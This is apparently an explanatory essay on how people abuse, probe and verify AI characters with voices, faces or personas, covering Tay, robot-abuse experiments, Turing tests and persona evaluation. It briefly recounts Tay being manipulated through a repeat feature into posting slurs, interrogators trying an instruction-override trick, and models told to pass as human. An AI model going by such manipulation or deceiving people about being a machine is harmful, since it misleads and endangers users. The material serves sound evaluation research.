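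The share of conversations in which users harassed the model differed more than thirteenfold between the 24 models that Zeng and colleagues compared. Most of that variation was already present in users' first messages, before the model had replied, so the models evidently attracted different users or different uses. A comparison of insults to Ani and insults to Grok's plain text version would therefore mostly reflect who chooses to talk to each.

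### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a young American woman and almost no embodiment beyond a profile picture. Users, some of whom organised on the message board 4chan, got it to post racist and sexist messages, partly by exploiting a feature that made it repeat what they told it. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack on a weakness the company had overlooked.

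Tay is a hard case for both hypotheses. Little about her suggested that she could suffer, so the lack of restraint is unsurprising, but she had no face to react with either. People wanted her to react in words, which anyone could see, and a shocking reply from a cheerful girl was more worth showing off than the same sentence from an anonymous account. Her character may therefore have invited provocation even without an avatar.

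The persona may have mattered less than the publicity and the bot's repetition of users' messages, though. A dull corporate bot that published whatever strangers told it to would probably have attracted trouble too. Lee pointed out that XiaoIce, a similar Microsoft chatbot with some 40 million users in China, had not had the same experience, but it ran on different platforms in a different political setting.

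Tay's case also mixes provocation with testing. The first person to find that she would repeat anything learned something about the system, but the people who then used the trick to spread slurs did not. Much of their provocation was probably aimed at Microsoft and the people who would read the posts, and hardly at Tay.

### Reactions and onlookers

An avatar's reaction to abuse can affect bystanders as well as the abuser. In *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms* (Tan, Vázquez and colleagues, 2018), 48 people did a memory task beside a man who was secretly working for the researchers. When he got certain answers wrong, he abused Cozmo, a toy robot, starting with insults and ending by knocking it over. The robot either ignored him, acted sad and then angry, or looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds.

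People reported more distress when the robot shut down (5.7 out of 7) than when it acted sad and angry (4.5). They also thought the man had verbally mistreated it more (6.6, against 5.1 for both other versions), although his lines were the same. The angry robot may have looked able to defend itself, and some people found its noises annoying. If avatars work the same way, a character that falls silent after an insult may win more sympathy than one with a full range of hurt expressions.

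Almost everyone (45 of 48) put the robot back on its feet, but nobody explicitly told the man to stop. About half discouraged him indirectly, for example by asking why he was angry. Some acted because they felt bad for the robot, some because they wanted it to work, and one wrote "I don't have robot repair money". Several of those who didn't step in said it wasn't their place to tell a stranger how to treat an object.

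Since the man followed a script, the experiment can't show whether the robot's reactions or the bystanders' comments would make a real abuser stop. Tan and colleagues note that a robot in the mall had difficulty talking children out of abusing it, so the researchers there had it move closer to nearby adults instead. NAO's pleading persuaded some of the German students not to switch it off, but children who are enjoying a robot's reactions may enjoy its pleas too.

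Onlookers can encourage abuse. Children who bully robots say they do it partly because others are doing it, as well as for fun and out of curiosity. When someone insults Pip alone at home, nobody is there to be impressed or to disapprove.

Chatbots usually react by apologising, which doesn't seem to calm people down. In the conversations that Zeng and colleagues studied, hostile wording appeared in 3.2% of users' messages after an apology and 1.7% of their other replies. A mistake could cause both the apology and the anger. The link remained when replies in which the model had refused a request were excluded, and it weakened but did not disappear after allowing for whether the user had already been hostile. More than half of the genuine apologies the researchers checked only deflected the complaint, so users may have been reacting to hearing "sorry" instead of getting a correct answer. These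 were 2023 models, and newer ones that fix more mistakes should give people less cause for anger.

Viewers of AI livestreams can turn on one another as well as on the character. Neuro-sama's viewers mostly enjoy her insults, but not all hostility on AI streams is welcome. Gutierrez, Akdag and colleagues (2026), in *Livestream communities for AI-generated video content*, surveyed 60 viewers of channels that stream automated or prompt-based AI videos. Toxicity came from several sources and was associated with a weaker sense of community. Most viewers wanted the community to moderate itself. However, viewers engaged more with the AI and with users' prompts than with one another, so few may be inclined to step in when somebody types something cruel.

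## Probing: whether people test a characterful system more or less

A dog owner who doubts Pip can test him in four ways. She can verify his advice by looking up ibuprofen on a veterinary poison line's website before giving the dog a pill. The other three ways are kinds of probing, where she learns from Pip's own replies. She can explore his abilities by asking whether he reads X-rays, check for mistakes by asking about a drug she already knows is dangerous, or ask whether a person is typing his replies.

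A character could encourage one kind of testing and discourage another. If Pip is funny, his owner might spend an evening asking him silly questions without ever checking his answers on a website. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to use the same system with or without a character, then measured how much they tested it and what they found. The evidence comes from studies that varied only a voice or a persona, and from interviews with people about assistants they already used.

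### More questions, fewer discoveries

The number of questions people ask is a poor measure of how much they learn, because they also have to notice when an answer is bad. Suppose a system fails on any one question with probability p, and a person recognises a failure with probability r. They then notice a failure on any one question with probability pr. If the questions are independent, the chance of noticing at least one failure in n questions is 1 − (1 − pr)^n.

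Suppose, using assumed numbers, that Pip and a plain text box run on the same model, which fails on 2% of questions (p = 0.02). One owner asks the text box 50 questions and recognises every failure (r = 1), so her chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. Another owner asks Pip the same 50 questions but recognises only three in ten failures (r = 0.3), because she takes some for jokes and misses others that she heard only once. Her chance of noticing at least one is 1 − 0.994^50, or 26%.

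Pip's owner would have to ask about 168 questions to get back to 64%. If she enjoys his company so much that she asks 100, twice as many as the other owner, her chance is still only 45%. People can therefore test a characterful system more and still learn less about it.

A low r also makes a clean record misleading. Suppose each owner asks 50 questions and notices nothing wrong. The owner who would have recognised any failure can be 95% confident that the system fails less than about 6% of the time. At the same confidence level, Pip's owner can only conclude that he fails less than about 19% of the time.

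The formula doesn't account for overlap between questions, such as fifty versions of the same joke, or for people seeing failures that aren't there. A character may also change p, because its instructions alter the answers and people ask it different things. The hardest value to estimate is r. When Gaiser and Utz had people hear answers instead of reading them, mistakes reduced the answers' credibility less, which suggests that a voice lowers r. But someone can notice a mistake and still rate the answer generously.

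### Checking a spoken answer

People may check less when using any AI, even one without a voice or face. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues in which people using an AI sought outside confirmation less often and tended to agree with it whether it was right or wrong.

In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, a voice did not change how likely people were to say they would check an answer. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, so researchers increasingly record what people do. *The Decision to Verify*, an experiment on chatbot warmth, logs the web addresses participants visit, which shows whether they search the web or ask a second AI. The same log would work in an experiment that showed an avatar to half the participants.

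Text experiments show that presentation can change how much people check an AI system's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with help from a language model and could click the links it provided or run their own searches. Some saw how uncertain the model was about the individual relations it stated. This display was meant to encourage caution, but they clicked links less often than the baseline group, and one explained that the tool had already summarised the key information. Others saw a single uncertainty rating for the whole answer, and they checked more when the model was wrong than when it was right, as one would want.

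Listeners often can't check what they hear. *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) points out that sighted people use spoken search when they can't read, for example while driving or cooking. A laboratory comparison with everyone sitting at a desk would therefore probably underestimate how much less people verify when they listen.

Blind people face the problem of checking spoken answers every day. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) presents a map that readers explore by touch and sound, and reviews how blind people make these checks. They try the machine on something they already know, use another sense, ask a sighted person or run a second device. This takes effort, and by the time they have found a check, the spoken answer is gone. In one of the studies it reviews, blind and low-vision people who believed a recognition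 tool were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. Users of image description tools also often blame their own photograph when a low-stakes answer is wrong, so they learn nothing about the system from the error.

When people test a system on something familiar, r is close to 1 because they know the right answer, but systems usually get widely known facts right. With assumed numbers again, a system might fail on 0.5% of the questions an ordinary owner can answer herself and on 2% of the questions she can't, and she would catch three in ten of those harder failures. Her chance of exposing a failure is then nearly the same for each familiar question (0.005) as for each unfamiliar one (0.006). A vet would expose failures much more often, because she knows the answers to obscure questions too.

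### When talking replaces thinking

People may check an AI less when they talk to it because they think less carefully while speaking. Shi and Xue (2026), in *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, studied people producing work with an AI under set rules. In their pilot study, people who used voice produced significantly worse work. They also gave the AI instructions in fragments and engaged less deliberately with the task.

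Shi and Xue call this the Fluency-Control Paradox. Typing is slow enough to make people think about what they want, and voice removes that delay. A smooth conversation also feels like the product of careful thought, so people don't notice that they have skipped the thinking. If this is right, a more fluent voice makes the problem worse. The problem would also extend from writing instructions to checking answers, since people who feel they have already thought an answer through have little reason to check it.

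Only some of these results are firm. The gap between people's trust and how far the AI deserved it grew with voice, and expertise seemed to protect people, but both were only trends in the expected direction. The drop in quality could also have a more mundane explanation, which is that dictating a list of rules is hard because speakers can't look back over earlier rules while composing the next. Letting people edit the transcript before sending it would help to decide between the two explanations. If quality recovered, the lost chance to revise was probably the cause.

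Talking to an AI doesn't always make people's thinking poorer. Jain and Wang (2026), in *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation*, link arguing aloud with an AI opponent to producing more varied ideas. They suspect that the evidence that AI makes people think alike comes largely from typed conversations and may partly reflect the effects of writing. Producing varied ideas is different from checking facts, but the contrast with Shi and Xue suggests that the AI's role matters, because people have to respond to an opponent but can accept a helper's answer and move on. Pip might therefore prompt more checking by asking what is written on the packet than by nodding.

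### Noticing that something is wrong

*Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (Łajewska and Spina, 2024) reports two crowdsourced studies of answers to open-ended questions. People noticed incomplete answers more easily than problems with whether the question could be answered at all. Their satisfaction depended mostly on the answer's diversity, not its factual correctness. An owner could therefore be satisfied with a well-rounded, confident answer to a question that has no known answer. Since r is already low for this kind of failure in text, a voice or face has less room to lower it.

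A voice can also be designed to raise r. Nowrin and Vertanen studied a different kind of error, in which a speech recogniser mishears the user, who has to catch the mistake by listening to the text read back. When the audio slowed down where the recogniser was unsure, people's ability to detect errors rose by 12% in relative terms, which would be, for example, a rise from catching 50% of errors to catching 56%.

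A character could do something similar with doubtful facts by sounding hesitant when the model is uncertain. This would work only if the hesitation tracked the uncertainty. People who relied on the face of an avatar like Deskmate's, whose expressions don't depend on the meaning of its words, would misjudge which answers to check.

### Jokes as a way in

Probing for abilities often begins as play. For *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users of the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana between November 2014 and February 2015. All but one had started by playing, for example by looking for jokes the makers had hidden behind particular phrases. One said he began this way because "you just don't know what you can ask it". In most cases the play led to longer use, as people moved on from jokes to calendars and reminders.

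The jokes therefore got people to explore, but also gave a false impression of what the assistant could do. One participant, Denise, was surprised that Siri couldn't follow her requests, saying "she nailed the jokes though". Siri's jokes were prepared replies to set phrases, so a good one was no evidence that it could recognise speech or understand a request. Luger and Sellen argue that humour implied the assistant was intelligent, and that people without technical knowledge were the most likely to believe it.

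People then stopped testing quickly. Most gave up on a task after two to six failures and used the assistant for simple things such as reminders. One woman gave Siri the benefit of the doubt until she decided "you're always going to be rubbish". Someone who gives up so early won't find out if the assistant later improves. Less technical users also tended to blame themselves when it failed, like the blind users who blamed their photographs.

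Only two of the 14 users tested their assistants systematically. One, Graham, told Siri who his parents were and then asked it to remind him to call his mother when he reached his father's house, to see whether it could combine the facts. Both men had practical reasons to want the assistant to work, and this seems to have mattered more than its charm.

The closest thing to a comparison of characters is between Siri and Google Now. People saw Siri as having a personality and used Google Now as a voice-operated search engine. None of the Google Now users called it "he" or "she", and they had a more accurate idea of what it could do. But only five of the 14 people interviewed used Google Now, two of them alongside Siri, and those who chose it may already have been more technically minded, so the interviews can't show that Siri's personality caused its users' inflated expectations.

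Frequent mishearing had the benefit of teaching users to check the assistants' work. Everyone in the study wanted to see complicated tasks on the screen before trusting them, and even the two most committed users would not send an email without reading it first. Current assistants make that sort of mistake much less often, so people get fewer reminders to check for the mistakes that remain.

Playing with a character can now reveal more about the system than it did in 2015, because the same language model writes both the jokes and the advice. If Pip remembers a running joke about a cat for half an hour, that is evidence that he can keep track of a conversation, but not that he knows the safe dose of a painkiller. The character can also hide abilities. When Neuro-sama gets a sum wrong, the model may be bad at sums, or it may be following instructions to be funny. Her chat is full of questions,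 but people who ask in the hope of a funny reply will count few replies as failures. Asking the same question again, plainly and outside the game, helps to distinguish a gap in the model's abilities from a feature of the persona.

### Person or machine

Researchers have used a Turing test to directly compare AI systems with and without a persona. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports results first released in 2025 from tests in which 126 students and 158 online participants took turns as interrogator and human witness. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and the interrogator talked to the person and the machine at once on a split screen.

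Every language model was told to convince the interrogator that it was human. Some were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 69% | 76% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% |
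| Llama 3.1 with the persona | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 without it | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA, from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |

The persona roughly doubled the rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human, from 36% to 73% overall. Interrogators facing the persona did worse than chance. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person and of an AI, so a machine can match the idea of a person better than a real person does. Some judged ELIZA, a very crude program, to be human because it seemed too unhelpful to be an AI. One wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude". In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

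The interrogators knew that one witness was a machine and that their task was to identify it, but in 61% of games they made small talk about daily life or personal details. In half of games they asked about opinions, feelings or humour. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%.

Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen note that models can easily describe such experiences because they learn from a great deal of text about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange, such as nonsense, or tried a well-known way of getting a model to ignore its instructions. Few did either, and those who did may simply have been better interrogators.

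The slang and shyness had prepared the machine for small talk, which mostly tests the persona. Most of these questions were therefore unlikely to expose it, and asking more of them should not help much. A second experiment fits this. Jones and Bergen gave 15 minutes per game to 205 online participants, who exchanged nearly three times as many messages as in the shorter games. Interrogators still picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time and Llama 56% of the time, both with the persona. Llama's rate was lower than the 65% among online participants in the shorter games, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. The number of messages in a game did not affect interrogators' accuracy.

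Knowing a lot about language models or frequently using chatbots did not help either. The students did better than the online participants, perhaps because they could ask a supposed fellow student questions whose answers they knew, such as where to eat on campus. The blind users did the same when they tried a machine on something familiar.

People can tell without testing that a cartoon vet isn't a human vet. But a person can be controlling a drawn character, as with ordinary VTubers. With lifelike voices and faces, the question of whether a person is involved arises for everyone.

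### The test with a voice and a face

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, ran a Turing test for speech. Volunteers recorded short conversations with nine voice systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 397 people judged these recordings and others of conversations between humans. No system passed. Judges took the systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, depending on the system, and recognised real people as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

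Judges recognised the machines mainly by their delivery. The machines remembered what had been said and made sense, but their rhythm was too regular, and they rarely hesitated, said "um" or took an audible breath. The judges most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the least familiar, whereas familiarity made no difference in the typed tests. Experience may help people recognise a machine's speech more than its writing. However, the judges in the speech test only listened to recordings and could not ask questions, so the test measured what people notice, not how well they probe.

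The systems that Li and colleagues tested often said they were assistants. To keep them in character, the researchers gave some of them a human role, such as the speaker's mother, and discarded recordings in which a system revealed that it was a machine. The result is also dated, since the systems come from 2025 and newer ones can murmur agreement while the user is talking.

In October 2026 Tavus, a company that makes lifelike avatars, reported that 48% of people believed they had been talking to a real person after a one-minute video call with its model Griffin. Zhang (2026), in the Chinese-language report *首次通过“视频图灵测试”*, puts this at 26 of 54 people, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system. With only 54 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 62%.

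The Griffin test was easier to pass than Jones and Bergen's, because people had only one minute and no human to compare the AI with. The 48% should also be compared with how often people accept a real caller as real, which Li and colleagues' results suggest is well below 100%. Even so, a minute is longer than many calls in which it matters who is speaking. Tavus has opened the model to only a few trusted testers because people so easily mistake it for a person. The company is also building in a compulsory disclosure, which EU law requires of AI systems that deal directly with people.

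People are becoming more suspicious of voices without getting better at judging them. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners on real recordings and on fakes from 138 systems. Compared with a 2021 study, listeners were about as good at spotting fakes, but their accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They probably kept up with better fakes partly by calling more voices fake overall, which also meant wrongly doubting more real people. The formula for noticing failures does not count these false alarms.

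### Testing with the character on and off

These results bear on whether evaluators of a product like Pip should test the model without its character, which is quicker and gives cleaner results, or test the product as people will use it.

Testing only the plain model would miss failures that the character introduces. The Turing tests show that a paragraph of instructions can change a model's behaviour enough to reverse people's verdicts. Instructions to be a reassuring vet might lead a model to answer a question about drugs that it would otherwise have referred to a professional. Some failures occur only in speech. Language Log's *"Voice AI" is really Text AI with a voice overlay* (2026) describes tests in which a caller's tone of voice contradicted their words. When a crying caller to the emergency services insisted that everything was fine, OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 ended the call. The systems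 could mostly recognise distress when asked about it directly, but they did not act on it unprompted. A tester who typed the caller's words would not have found this failure, and an avatar that nodded in sympathy would have hidden it from the caller.

Testing a system only with its character on doesn't show whether the character caused a failure. NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, audited the voice bots of leading AI companies and found that some repeated false claims when prompted, while Amazon's Alexa+ refused every time. Alexa+'s refusals show that a voice product can be made to resist false claims. Testing whether the voice makes a bot more likely to repeat them requires putting the same claims to the same model in text.

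Testing a model with and without its character shows which failures come from the character. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that evaluators put 200 questions about medicines to Pip and to the same model without him, repeating each question several times because the answers vary. If the plain model gives dangerous advice on 6 questions and Pip gives it on those 6 and 8 more, a better model would fix the 6 shared failures, but the other 8 would require changing Pip's instructions.

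Fixed questions measure only how the character changes the answers. To learn how it changes testing, researchers would have to assign people at random to one version, let them question it freely, and give them a reason to find faults, such as a payment for each real one. Experts could then read transcripts without the voice or face and count the failures. Suppose they found 20 failures in each version, and testers reported 6 of them with the character, Pip, and 14 with the plain model. The share reported, r, would be 0.3 for Pip and 0.7 for the plain model. Researchers would then know that the character had made failures harder to notice, regardless of how it affected the number of questions people asked.

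The choice of testers would affect the answer. Professional testers expect failures and often know the right answers, so their r is high with or without a character. They may correctly report that they find Pip as easy to test as a text box, while an owner who is fond of him still misses most of his mistakes.
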